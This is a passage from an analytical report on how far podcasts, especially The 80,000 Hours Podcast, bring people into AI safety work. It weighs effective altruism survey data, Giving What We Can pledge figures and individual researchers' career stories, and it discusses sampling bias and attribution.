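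The case study closest to technical AI safety does not mention the podcast. Zac Kenton was doing a doctorate in theoretical physics when he found effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours career guide. He decided to switch to AI safety and worked as a data scientist. An adviser at 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning, and he later took a research post in that subject at Oxford. The appendix also quotes a listener who had already read a lot about AI safety and found that the ideas finally made sense during the interview with Paul Christiano, but the quote does not mention a change of career.

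Later figures are larger. *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reported 188 "criteria-based plan changes" and a net 11 new "top plan changes" in the 2020 review, but still did not divide them between the podcast, the website and the other programmes.

In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 1,021 respondents said the organisation had increased their impact, according to results quoted by Vaidehi, a reader who questioned it about its impact in 2023. Of these, 266 had taken a different job or course of graduate study and estimated at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. If their estimates were right, 80,000 Hours was responsible for at least about 80 of these changes (266 × 0.3). Staff considered 19 of the 266 cases the most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive.

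The 266 people had gone into many fields. They most often named the website as the most important cause of their career change, ahead of the podcast, though a listener who later found a vacancy on the website might credit the website. Of those who took the survey, 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and an online forum, had also influenced their career plans, so two organisations could both count the same career change as a success.

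The 266 cases cannot show how common such changes are among listeners, because of how 80,000 Hours found its respondents. It promoted the survey three times in its newsletter and twice on the podcast. It also bought social media adverts, emailed everyone it had advised, and contacted people who had already told staff that it had helped them get a job. Team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had affected. The survey asked how people first heard of 80,000 Hours, which might have shown how many came through the podcast, but many respondents missed the question, possibly because of a software fault.

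How a survey recruits respondents can greatly affect its results. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes some results from a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, a group that helped newcomers to the field. In a comment on that analysis, someone who had worked on the survey estimated from the timing of the replies that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. If the survey had asked people what influenced them, Miles would probably have come near the top because so many of his viewers took part. Promoting a survey on a podcast can inflate the podcast's score in the same way.

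80,000 Hours has also interviewed people in depth to judge whether it caused their career changes, and last analysed these case studies in 2020. Brenton Mayer, who had been responsible for evaluating the organisation's impact, said in a discussion of its review for 2021 and 2022 that this work took hundreds of hours. He also said that raters often disagreed with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier scores, and that interviewees may have been too kind because the interviewer worked for 80,000 Hours. The organisation cannot publish the case studies, and it has said that much of its other impact data contains personal details or belongs to other groups. It may therefore know more about the podcast's effect on careers than outsiders can check.

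Staff also said in that discussion that people make an important career change about two years, on average, after first hearing of 80,000 Hours. Listening time doubled between 2020 and 2022, so many people who discovered the podcast during that growth would not have changed jobs in time for the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported knowing of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, and 24 who had got posts with some help from its candidate searches for employers. For the podcast, it published listening hours and subscriber numbers instead. A job board is easier to evaluate because a user clicks on a particular vacancy and can later say whether they got it, whereas a podcast listener may apply for something two years after hearing an episode.

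80,000 Hours could still learn more from its own users. One year's survey had a new podcast section, which 80,000 Hours advertised to listeners. That section covered which kinds of episode they liked and what extra resources they used, while the rest of the survey covered effects on their careers. 80,000 Hours could start by comparing career changes among frequent listeners and people who used only the website, though the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

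### What training programmes could ask

Many people apply to training programmes before they have a job in the field, so application forms are a good place to ask about podcasts. These programmes include MATS, BlueDot Impact, ARENA (a course in the engineering skills that safety research needs) and SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors for remote research. The forms can cover rejected applicants as well as accepted ones, which would reduce the survivorship bias that affects surveys of established researchers, though they would still miss listeners who never apply.

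Roughly 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. If 5% of them had named a podcast, that would be 110 people, and six of them would have received offers at the average offer rate. If 12 had received offers, podcast listeners would have been unusually strong applicants. They might have learned something useful from podcasts, or people with more experience might be more likely to listen to them.

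Older surveys of learners were mostly about what people needed next. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers 61 people who answered a survey for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course later run by BlueDot. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding. The analysis gives no figure for podcasts. A commenter who had worked on the AI Safety Support survey remembered that a substantial share of respondents, somewhere between 20% and 70%, wanted help that already existed but didn't know about it. A question on a programme's form could show how often people learn about such help from podcasts.

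The wording of the question would affect the answer. Someone might listen to AXRP for two years, then see MATS on a job board and apply. If MATS asked "How did you hear about us?", they would name the job board. If it asked what first interested them in AI safety, they might name a book they had read before they heard the podcast. To find out how the podcast influenced them in between, a programme would have to ask about it directly, which would risk the same prompting effect that Open Philanthropy found in 2020.

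A programme can't establish from a form who would have applied without listening to a podcast. It could get closer by asking several podcasts to announce its next round, choosing at random which ones announce it first, and comparing applications from each show's listeners before the other shows follow. This would measure how an announcement affects existing listeners, but not how much two years of listening had made them want to apply.

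## Do podcasts bring in newcomers, or move people who are already interested?

Podcasts both bring in newcomers and move people who are already interested, though different podcasts probably do each. The evidence comes mainly from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. The survey measures how people enter effective altruism, not how they enter AI safety.

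Rethink Priorities recruits survey respondents through an online forum, newsletters and organisations such as 80,000 Hours, so it reaches committed members of the effective altruism community more easily than casual ones. Just over 2,000 people took part in 2020 and more than 3,500 in 2022. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives a figure of roughly 1,850 for 2024.

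Respondents choose the one source where they first heard of effective altruism, then tick everything that was important for getting them involved. Since 2020, they have also named the largest influences on their ability to do good. Someone might first hear of the movement on a general interview show, get involved through a student group, and later pick a career with help from The 80,000 Hours Podcast. The general show would appear in the first answer, and The 80,000 Hours Podcast perhaps only in the third.

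### Where people first heard of effective altruism

In the 2019 survey, 5.6% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism on a podcast. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* put the figure at 15.2% for people who had got involved in 2020, almost as high as the figures for 80,000 Hours (16.5%) and personal contacts (17.1%). The two podcast figures aren't directly comparable, because the 5.6% covers people who joined at any time and the 15.2% covers only new arrivals. Across all respondents, the share for podcasts rose by between 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points.

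Much of this was due to Sam Harris, who discusses philosophy, science and religion on his podcast Making Sense. He accounted for 59% of the podcast answers from people who got involved in 2020. If those who named a show were typical, about 9% of all 2020 newcomers first heard of effective altruism from Harris. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* found a similar pattern, with Harris's show making up 62.6% of the podcasts that respondents named.

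In 2024, 136 survey respondents, about 7% of the sample, said they had first heard of effective altruism on a podcast. Around 69 of them named Making Sense, 12 named The Tim Ferriss Show, 10 named Rationally Speaking and seven named The Ezra Klein Show, while 18 did not specify a podcast. All four shows have a general audience. AXRP and the Dwarkesh Podcast were not among the most common answers, but neither show is about effective altruism, so the survey is weak evidence of how many people they have introduced to AI safety.

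Podcasts were a less common starting point for people who joined after 2022 than for those who joined between 2015 and 2022. Harris's interviews may have already reached most of the listeners they were going to reach. The podcast category also depends so heavily on Making Sense that a few years without a popular episode on the subject would shrink it. The number of people who started with podcasts could have held steady even as their share fell, because the shares of all sources add up to 100% and the share for 80,000 Hours grew to 24.6% of the most recent newcomers.

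Podcast listeners might account for some of the growth of 80,000 Hours, because a person who discovered effective altruism through The 80,000 Hours Podcast could reasonably choose either "podcast" or "80,000 Hours" in the survey. In 2019, the team checked by reading the details respondents had added. Of 115 people who described the podcast that introduced them, only about one mentioned the 80,000 Hours show. Among 92 people who had chosen "80,000 Hours", few mentioned the show. About 23% of this group had been searching for something like "careers that do the most good", and 17% had heard of the organisation from someone they knew.

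The survey team therefore suggested that the show might mostly reach people who had already heard of effective altruism. Their evidence is weak, because some respondents who wrote that they had found 80,000 Hours may have left out the podcast. But the suggestion fits the show's format, since few people start a three-hour interview without an earlier interest in the subject or a recommendation.

In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents said they already knew about effective altruism when they came across the organisation. The figure covers the website, job board and advice calls as well as the podcast. A large minority had not heard of the movement, so 80,000 Hours as a whole brings in newcomers.

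### What helped people get more involved

More respondents choose podcasts when they can tick several sources, but the same is true of every other source. These are some of the 2024 results, and the podcast figures are approximate.

| Source | First heard of effective altruism there | Important for getting involved |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contacts | 17.9% | 45.0% |
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% |
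| Local and university groups | about 8% | 30.6% |
| Podcasts | about 7% | about 20% |

Respondents who ticked at least one source ticked 3.73 on average, so a source equally good at introducing people and at involving them further should score nearly four times as high in the right-hand column. Groups and 80,000 Hours do roughly that. Podcasts score about three times as high, so this comparison gives no evidence that podcasts in general are better at deepening an interest than at starting one. The comparison is rough because the two lists of options differ slightly, and most responses crediting The 80,000 Hours Podcast are probably counted in the row for 80,000 Hours.

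Highly engaged respondents chose podcasts more often than less engaged ones did (22.8% against 16.5%). Highly engaged respondents were those who had, for example, attended an effective altruism conference, applied for career coaching or worked for an organisation in the movement. The difference is weak evidence that podcasts turn casual followers into committed ones, because engaged people credited most things more often, and the gap was much wider for personal contacts (60.9% against 26.5%), groups (40.5% against 19%) and books (36.1% against 18.3%). Engaged people have also had more reason to look for podcasts about the movement, so their commitment may have led them to listen.

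In both 2020 and 2022, less engaged people were more likely to say they *first* heard of the movement through a podcast. This may be because people who came through podcasts had joined more recently, and newer members are usually less engaged. In 2022, the podcast group had been involved for 2.6 years on average, compared with 4.8 years for those who came through a TED talk. But of the 145 Harris recruits whom Sleegers and Moss could classify, more than half (79) were highly engaged.

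The strongest result for a career advice podcast comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, in which 20.6% of respondents named The 80,000 Hours Podcast among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. Personal contacts (38.7%) and the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%) ranked highest, but the podcast was nearly level with all books about effective altruism combined (21.5%). Most respondents also reported some significant interaction with the show in the previous year. The podcast was therefore important to about a fifth of those already in the movement, even though it had introduced few people to effective altruism.

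"Ability to have a positive impact" is a broad phrase. A respondent might have meant that an episode changed their choice of career, helped them choose a charity, or kept them motivated. In 2019, many respondents also mentioned the podcast as something that had kept them involved. This is valuable to the movement, but it does not necessarily add researchers to any field.

The figure was only 11.0% in 2022, mainly because Rethink Priorities had changed the question. Respondents in 2020 could name an influence from any point in their lives, while those in 2022 could name only influences from the previous 12 months.

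In the 2022 survey results, respondents who prioritised longtermist causes, which include risks from AI, were more likely to name The 80,000 Hours Podcast as an influence on their ability to do good than those who prioritised nearer-term causes such as global poverty. The second group was more likely to name other podcasts. The show had not yet turned towards AI, though it had already published many interviews about the long-run future.

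### People who left, and people whom 80,000 Hours sent

The survey team compares newcomers from different years by asking current members when they joined, which misses everyone who has since left. David Moss, who works on the survey, estimated that more than 60% of the people who joined in 2015 had probably dropped out by 2020.

Losses on this scale make recent sources look more effective than old ones. Suppose a book recruited 100 people in 2015 and a podcast recruited 100 in 2020. If 60 of the book's recruits and none of the podcast's had left by the 2020 survey, the podcast would appear to have recruited two and a half times as many people. In the 2020 data, Harris had more than twice as many mentions as *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's 2015 book. Moss warned against taking this lead at face value, and the difference in timing could explain a lot of it.

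Percentages within a single year's newcomers are safer, because they change only if people from one source leave faster than people from another. Suppose 1,000 people joined in one year, 150 of them through podcasts. If 30% of those 150 and 40% of the others are still around four years later, a survey of everyone left would include 45 podcast listeners among 385 people. The podcast share would have dropped from 15% to about 12% without any change in how people joined.

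If podcast listeners leave faster than average, the 2024 survey understates how many people podcasts brought in before 2022, and the decline since then was steeper than it looks. If they stay longer, the decline was smaller than it looks. The published results do not include departure rates by source, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

80,000 Hours also affects the survey's results by sending its audience to take it. In 2020 it referred 25% of respondents. When Rethink Priorities removed those people, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to around 8%, and the share who considered 80,000 Hours important for getting involved fell from about half to around 45%. In 2024 it referred 18.5% of respondents, and when they were removed, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%.

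Removing everyone whom 80,000 Hours referred to the survey overcorrects, as Rethink Priorities points out. People who discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours are more likely to read its newsletter and find the survey there, and they belong in the results. The true figure is probably between the figures with and without these referrals. In 2022, the same test lowered the share naming The 80,000 Hours Podcast as an influence from 11.0% to 9.3%, so referrals do not account for most of its support.

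Other podcasts may be slightly more important than their share suggests, because the total includes people sent by 80,000 Hours. Excluding those people would raise the 2024 podcast share only from about 7% to 9%, even if none of them had first heard of effective altruism on another podcast.

### A first introduction to AI safety

The survey team's suggestion seems to conflict with 80,000 Hours' claim that its podcast is among the projects that often first introduce people to AI safety. But 80,000 Hours gives no figures, and the claim also covers its AI in Context videos and AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress, so a video with millions of views could account for most of the introductions.

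Both statements can be true because they are about different subjects. A person might learn about effective altruism from a charity evaluator, donate to malaria prevention for two years, and then hear the case for working on AI in an episode of The 80,000 Hours Podcast. The EA Survey would record the charity evaluator as the first contact, even though the podcast introduced the person to AI safety. Many people seem to have followed a path like this. Earlier survey data suggested that around 60% of longtermists had previously prioritised a different cause.

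A podcast on many subjects is well suited to bringing in newcomers, since a listener who subscribes for the episodes on global health will sooner or later come across one about AI. Now that most episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast are about AI, it can still introduce newcomers to the subject, but it is less likely to reach people who subscribed for another reason. A reader of the 2024 survey results had a similar worry about 80,000 Hours as a whole, that people who joined because of malaria nets, and who might have become concerned about AI risk later, could leave at once if AI is the first thing they see.

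There is no figure for the share of the AI safety field that first heard a serious argument about AI risk on a podcast. The survey of people working on global catastrophic risks does not provide one, because respondents named what had mattered most to their careers. The EA Survey team could partly fill this gap by asking respondents who work on AI where they first heard about AI risk specifically.

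### Sam Harris, William MacAskill and the giving pledge

The best-measured case of podcast listeners taking action concerns donations. Harris interviewed MacAskill in 2016 and again in 2020. Giving What We Can, which MacAskill helped to start, invites people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and new members can say on the sign-up form how they found it. *The most successful EA podcast of all time* (Gertler, 2021) reports Giving What We Can's estimate that more than 600 people took the pledge partly because of the two episodes. Roughly 600 others signed up for a trial pledge, a smaller, temporary commitment.

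Giving What We Can added "podcast" to the options on its form in October 2020, shortly before the second episode. About 800 people then chose it, but only 123 wrote which podcast they meant. Of these, 107 (87%) named Harris. Giving What We Can assumed the same proportion of the other 700 or so meant Harris, which added about 600 people. Around 500 others had mentioned Harris on the form before the podcast option existed. Together these make about 1,200 sign-ups, which matches the 600 full pledges plus the 600 trial pledges.

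About half of the total is therefore an extrapolation from 123 people, who may not have been typical. Harris had spent several minutes recommending Giving What We Can, so his listeners may have remembered where they heard of it better than people who heard a brief mention on another show. If only 59% of the others had come from Harris, the share in the 2020 EA Survey, the total would be about 1,000. Even if none of them had, the effect would still be large, at about 600 sign-ups, or perhaps 300 full pledges.

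People who filled in the form chose 1.8 sources on average, so many had also heard of Giving What We Can in some other way. One commenter on Gertler's post had already decided to give more to charity and found the 2016 episode by searching online for effective charities. This person would count as a success for the podcast, but the episode increased their enthusiasm for something they already meant to do. Another commenter had signed up because of Harris's interview with a different guest, Toby Ord, so a mention of Harris does not always refer to the MacAskill episodes.

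Tim Ferriss, who has a larger audience, also interviewed MacAskill, but only eight people told Giving What We Can that they had come from that show. Harris's raw count of 107 is a fairer comparison than the extrapolated 600, and it is still about 13 times as large. Timing also put Ferriss at a disadvantage, because Giving What We Can added the question about sources to its form more than a year after his episode.

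Gertler thinks the hosts explain much of the difference. Harris carries no advertising and rarely endorses anything, while Ferriss recommends many things in every episode. Giving What We Can was 23rd in the list of links on the web page for Ferriss's interview. Harris also acted on the advice, promising $3,500 a month to a malaria charity after the first interview and 10% of the profits from a meditation app, Waking Up, after the second. Many listeners already came to Harris for ideas about how to live, and the second interview was presented as short lessons for the app's users.

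Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on the post, thought the audience mattered even more. In his view, Harris's listeners like technical and philosophical subjects, are willing to consider unusual ideas, and resemble members of the effective altruism movement in other ways. They were not a random sample of the public, though they may never have heard of the movement. General interview shows that host alignment researchers probably also reach some listeners who already have the training and curiosity the research requires.

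The episodes were also part of a wider effort. A commenter from Giving What We Can wrote under the 2022 survey results that Harris's decision to join had taken a lot of work behind the scenes and had contributed significantly to the 2020 jump in podcast recruitment. An organisation hoping to repeat the result would need more than an invitation to a popular show.

### Why a pledge is easier to prompt than a career

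A listener can take the pledge on the evening they hear about it. They fill in a form and keep their job, and nobody has to select them. They can also choose a charity later. The economics study *Pledge first, Think Later! How Giving Pledges Increase Donations to Cost-Effective Charities* examines whether splitting the decision this way makes it simpler and so improves the choice.

Keeping the promise costs much more than making it, but little stops people from giving up. Members do not have to report their donations, according to Giving What We Can's *How do you keep track of whether I follow through*, and Whitfield, a researcher at the organisation, notes that they can resign using a form.

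Many people who take the 10% pledge seem to stop donating. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that only about 30% of them were recording donations five years later. Some of the rest may give without recording it, but surveys of these members found no clear sign that most of them did. If Harris's 600 behave like the average member, about 180 will still be recording donations after five years.

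Some of those 180 would have given the money anyway. Whitfield estimated from members' survey answers that Giving What We Can causes only 33% of the donations its members make. Applying that share to the 180 leaves the equivalent of about 60 lasting donors. This is a rough figure because Harris's listeners may differ from other members, and the 33% measures the organisation's influence, not the podcast's.

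Most of the difficulties in a career change come at the start. If Ines had heard MacAskill on Making Sense, she could have taken the pledge within ten minutes. But her route into research took two years, and she could have failed at any step, however persuasive the episode.

Places are also limited. Giving What We Can has no cap on membership, but MATS made only about 120 offers in summer 2026. If an episode had persuaded 600 more people to apply, and they were as strong on average as the existing applicants, the number of applicants would have risen from about 2,200 to 2,800. About 26 of the new applicants would have received offers that would otherwise have gone to other people. The episode would have added researchers only if its listeners were stronger than the people they replaced, or if the extra demand had led someone to fund more places.

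## What do individual career stories show?

Unlike survey percentages, a career story can show what a podcast did for someone and what else was going on at the time. Few technical researchers seem to have credited a podcast in a published career story. Most credit books, friends, workshops or advisers. Personal contacts also mattered to both guests on an episode of The 80,000 Hours Podcast about entering the field.

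### Olsson and Ziegler's route into engineering

In Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), the engineers Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler explain how they got jobs at leading AI companies without finishing a PhD.

Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT and done research on formal verification, proving mathematically that a program works. He had been hearing about AI safety for years and came to it through effective altruism. He started a PhD in machine learning at Stanford but went on leave after two weeks. He hardly knew the subject and had no research plan he believed in, and a false alarm about a heart condition made him reconsider.

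Ziegler asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Ziegler and a housemate studied for about six weeks, sometimes working 12 hours a day. According to the companion guide to the episode, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), they read 20 to 30 of the papers, at about two hours each. They also programmed a handful of the methods and tested them on simple tasks, then on Atari games. Each method took between two and ten days, and one bug alone took a week. OpenAI's interview tested these skills, and Ziegler got the job.

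Olsson left a neuroscience PhD at New York University after three years because she found the work solitary and slow. She wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder she knew slightly from MIT, and OpenAI gave her a trial project before hiring her as a software engineer. By the time of the episode she had moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.

Both told listeners to practise the work itself. Olsson thought "learn reinforcement learning" was a poor goal because nobody can tell when they have reached it, and that getting a particular algorithm to play an Atari game was a better one. She also suggested showing a written study plan to someone who already had the job, since they would probably say that half of it was unnecessary. She most often saw people fail by reading a great deal with no particular job in mind. Someone who listens to many podcasts could easily make the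 same mistake.

Olsson guessed that most software developers could make the switch if they had the time. Ziegler was less sure. When Wiblin asked whether other people could move as quickly as he had, he said that it was hard to say, that few had tried, and that he expected it to take somewhat longer. He had passed quickly over some of the basics in his interviews, and he knew he was lucky to be able to spend a couple of months trying. The episode's introduction is more optimistic. It contrasts his six weeks of preparation with the six years a PhD might have taken, and adds that he thinks many others may be able to do the same. 80,000 Hours later reused this version in its *AI safety researcher career review*, which presents both guests as examples to follow.

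It is unclear how many listeners followed them. Wiblin opened the episode by asking anyone whose plans had changed because of 80,000 Hours to fill in its annual survey, but the organisation does not seem to have published results for individual episodes. The best-documented response came from a listener who decided to collect more stories like these.

### What has changed since 2018

Some of the advice is out of date. Ziegler practised with TensorFlow, a programming library from Google, but within a few years most safety researchers had switched to its rival, PyTorch. His reading list suited OpenAI's safety team as it was in 2018, though he thought papers on another part of machine learning would have taught him just as much. Several vacancies in the companion guide have closed.

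Competition has changed too. In 2018, hardly anyone had an undergraduate degree focused on machine learning, so employers expected applicants to have gaps. Olsson barely knew TensorFlow when she joined Google Brain. OpenAI's safety team had about six people, and Ziegler was its first research engineer. Today many newcomers compete for a fellowship before they apply for a job, and MATS made offers to about 5% of its applicants for summer 2026.

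Some changes have made entry harder, but others have made it easier. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote in a note that software engineers seemed to be needed more than in 2018, and that they could enter the field with less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

The advice on how to learn has lasted better. The person at the 2026 Oxford conference who told Madeleine L to "do things", ideally with others, recommended much the same approach. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, written by someone who had tried to make the same move, also advises newcomers to email researchers about their papers, and describes conferences and shared offices as particularly important. A listener can copy Ziegler's reading list more easily than his contacts, since he worked with a housemate and got advice he called essential from the man who would lead his team.

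### The eleven interviews

The listener had liked the personal stories in the Olsson and Ziegler episode and wanted a larger sample. While working with an organisation called Nonlinear, the listener interviewed eleven people from different organisations and kinds of research for *How to become an AI safety researcher*.

All eleven had studied science, mathematics or engineering, most often computer science or mathematics, and most had done some research as undergraduates. Three had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the others had finished or were still doing one. All of them knew effective altruism or the rationality community, a related movement concerned with clear thinking, and most were active in one or both. Many had also attended a programme for early-career researchers. They recommended solid linear algebra, probability and calculus, and enough practice to train a model and find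 out why it is not working. Many thought a researcher should read at least one paper a day.

When the interviewer asked about influential reading, three people named *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and three named articles by 80,000 Hours. None of the short biographies mentions a podcast. This is partly because some of the eleven people began reading about AI safety long before any podcast on the subject existed, including Justin Shovelain around 2003 and Ramana Kumar in 2008.

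In each of these biographies, a book or a remark came early, and other people and institutions played a large part in what followed. Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* in 2017, during a PhD on another topic in AI. He taught himself a lot of mathematics, made a point of getting to know safety researchers, got an internship at CHAI, and then changed his research topic and supervisor. Kumar was doing a PhD on proving theorems by computer when he joined a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work. People he met there became collaborators, one of those collaborations won a grant, and Google DeepMind later hired him for its safety team. Dan Hendrycks went into AI instead of financial trading because someone suggested it in his first year at university.

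The interviewer warned that the 11 interviewees were not a random sample and that survivorship bias might affect the results. One commenter found that one in eight research staff at Redwood Research, five of 11 at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center had at least started a PhD, compared with nearly everyone interviewed. Another checked the backgrounds of 24 technical staff at Anthropic and found that 12 had PhDs, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning. One interviewee, Vael Gates, did not want to be counted as an AI safety researcher.

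Another commenter doubted that people should copy such paths, even when the descriptions are accurate. This person had programmed embedded devices for years before becoming a chief technology officer for hire, and would not recommend those years to anyone who wanted the same job. Similarly, a researcher may have spent 100 hours listening to a podcast and still think a newcomer should spend the time on something else.

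### Accounts that do mention a podcast

The clearest account comes from a software engineer who was still trying to enter the field. In a comment on an effective altruism forum, the engineer described learning the absolute basics of alignment from sources such as Rob Miles's videos and The 80,000 Hours Podcast's interviews with Chris Olah and Brian Christian. Two essays, by Neel Nanda and Scott Alexander, did most to convince the engineer that alignment was the most pressing problem. The engineer had also booked a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser and started emailing researchers for advice, and they were thinking of applying for a grant to study for three to six months.

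The podcast gave this engineer an introductory lesson. The essays had more influence on the choice of problem, and the engineer hoped advisers and mentors would help with the next steps. It is unclear from the comment what would have happened without the podcast, though someone this energetic would probably have found another introduction.

Of the other accounts, the two in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review come about as close as any to describing a podcast leading someone into technical AI safety. But Habiba Islam's job was not in technical research, and the listener who praised the Paul Christiano interview did not mention changing careers.

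Other people credit sources similar or connected to podcasts. In *My Journey Towards AI Safety Research*, Montoya (2025), a physicist, describes deciding to leave data science while working on fraud detection for the online retailer Mercado Libre. Montoya had followed AI for years and had come to feel that the work was not doing enough good. A Rob Miles video then led Montoya to AI safety research and 80,000 Hours, and from there to effective altruism. Montoya credits the video, 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and a sense of purpose for the decision. "80,000 Hours" here could mean the podcast, the articles or the job board, and the same ambiguity makes the survey answers hard to interpret.

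People in the field do recommend podcasts to each other. Someone with experience in data science searched an introductory course's chat group for members who had worked in machine learning before turning to safety. Three replied, all saying *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. None named a podcast as what had convinced them. When the same person asked the group for stories about how people with this background had got into the field, one suggestion was Stuart Russell's interview on Sam Harris's podcast.

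People can also leave podcasts out of their accounts because nobody asked about them. Ziegler said he had been "hearing more and more about AI safety over the years", which could include dozens of hours of podcasts or none.

### The Coefficient Giving stories

In 2026, Asya published eight career stories alongside the survey results. Asya had asked people whose work seemed especially valuable how they came to do it and which influences mattered most. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarized each story, and Asya lightly edited the summaries.

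Marius Hobbhahn's story starts in 2015, when someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He studied cognitive science and computer science and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022, a grant let him do safety research on the side. He paused the PhD, went through MATS in early 2023, and decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. He thought nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them.

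Ryan Kidd had read the online forum LessWrong at school, but he did not expect human-level AI soon until he came across effective altruism around 2020. He was doing a physics PhD in Queensland and helping to run the student group there. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, turned his attention towards AI. Two research institutes rejected him before he joined the MATS pilot. As a participant, he sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to join the team. He has helped lead MATS since late 2022.

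Several of the other stories involve personal invitations. Adam joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, and now works at Redwood. Max went to California expecting to stay three days. Someone he met at a retreat offered him a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material, and he stayed for six weeks.

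None of the eight summaries mentions a podcast, although each is only a paragraph long and may leave out smaller influences. One person, Catherine, found 80,000 Hours by searching online for career advice before university, but her summary then lists a book, a student group and two fellowships. She went into AI governance, and several of the others also work outside technical research.

Asya used these stories, like the survey results, to argue for more recruitment and training work, so they cannot show how often such programmes succeed. But Asya's team funds 80,000 Hours as well as MATS and university groups, so a story about the podcast would also have supported the argument. The selection probably favours funded projects over independent shows such as the Dwarkesh Podcast, with less of a bias towards workshops over The 80,000 Hours Podcast.

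Together with the eleven interviews, this makes 19 stories without a podcast, but they are only weak evidence against podcasts. If 9% of people in the field would name The 80,000 Hours Podcast, as the 2023 survey suggests, there is about a one-in-six chance that nobody in a random group of 19 would name it (0.91¹⁹ ≈ 0.17). These 19 people were not a random sample, and several had chosen their direction before the podcast began.

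Asya's explanation for the pattern is more useful than the count. People often follow AI safety online in an abstract, detached way, and Asya suspects that meeting others at the same stage of life makes them take changing careers seriously. Asya also thinks an event can work without being exceptionally good, whereas written or recorded material usually has to be. This is speculation from anecdotes, but if it is right, a podcast may prepare many listeners for a decision they later make at a workshop, and they will mention the workshop when they tell their stories.

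### How to weigh a story

Stories deserve more weight when the person wrote them close to the decision, before success or failure could change how they remembered it. Montoya wrote in June 2025, while changing direction, and the software engineer listed steps that were only partly complete. Hobbhahn was looking back more than ten years to his first week at university, and because he now runs a safety organisation, he may remember a book about superintelligence better than other events that week.

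Specific decisions are also easier to check than general inspiration. Two accounts of how Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, chose his career show the difference. In the eleven interviews, he came across 80,000 Hours' suggestion that machine learning research could do a lot of good, tried a project and enjoyed it. In 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he was about to leave an internship and postpone his PhD to start a robotics company with a friend. After a last-minute call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, he decided that he should probably get more research experience instead. The second account describes a call, a choice and a reason, so his friend or the adviser could confirm or dispute it. However, it comes from the organisation that employed the adviser, which has an interest in telling it that way.

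A researcher compiling a survey would credit 80,000 Hours' suggestion about machine learning if they read only the interviews, but its advice service if they read only the profile. Either way, they would miss any influence that Perez didn't think to mention.

Most accounts contain the least detail about what the person would have done otherwise, though this matters most for judging counterfactual influence. A philosophy student at the University of California, Irvine, said he would not have taken AI safety research seriously without his conversations with an older student. A supporter quoted in Asya's post said a career grant and a fellowship had started the person's career in AI governance much sooner, but that the person would probably have got there anyway. Both speakers were grateful, but only the student credited the help with more than an earlier start.

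Irpan (2024), in *switching to ai safety*, gives more detail about the alternative, which was to stay in robotics research. Irpan left partly out of curiosity about whether the change was possible, and had enough of a safety net to survive if it went badly. An acquaintance had argued for staying because the job market rewards specialists, and Irpan admits the argument had some force. Naming the job and the reasons for keeping it lets a reader judge how close the decision was.

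Guests who give career advice on podcasts often stress luck. Olsson said that OpenAI happened to be hiring quickly in the year she left her PhD. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he owed his early success mostly to luck, including good timing. Listeners may copy what these guests did without considering the conditions that made it work.

Career advice often rests on stories from successful people. In an interview that reappeared in 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, said he had formed his views mostly by asking people who were doing great things how they got there, and that it is hard to have well-justified beliefs about careers. Wiblin raised the same difficulty with Olsson and Ziegler and asked them for stories of failure. Ziegler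 remembered a couple of good software engineers who had tried out for OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too frustrating, though one of them stayed in AI safety by going to work for MIRI.

People who try AI safety and then leave it altogether rarely publish an account. Accounts written at the time of the decision, like Montoya's, are useful partly because they are written before anyone knows the outcome. Montoya hoped to be doing interpretability research at an AI company or a safety start-up within about two years, by mid-2027. A second post then, whatever the outcome, would be better evidence than another success story from someone already in the field.

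## Can listeners learn research taste and open problems from an interview?

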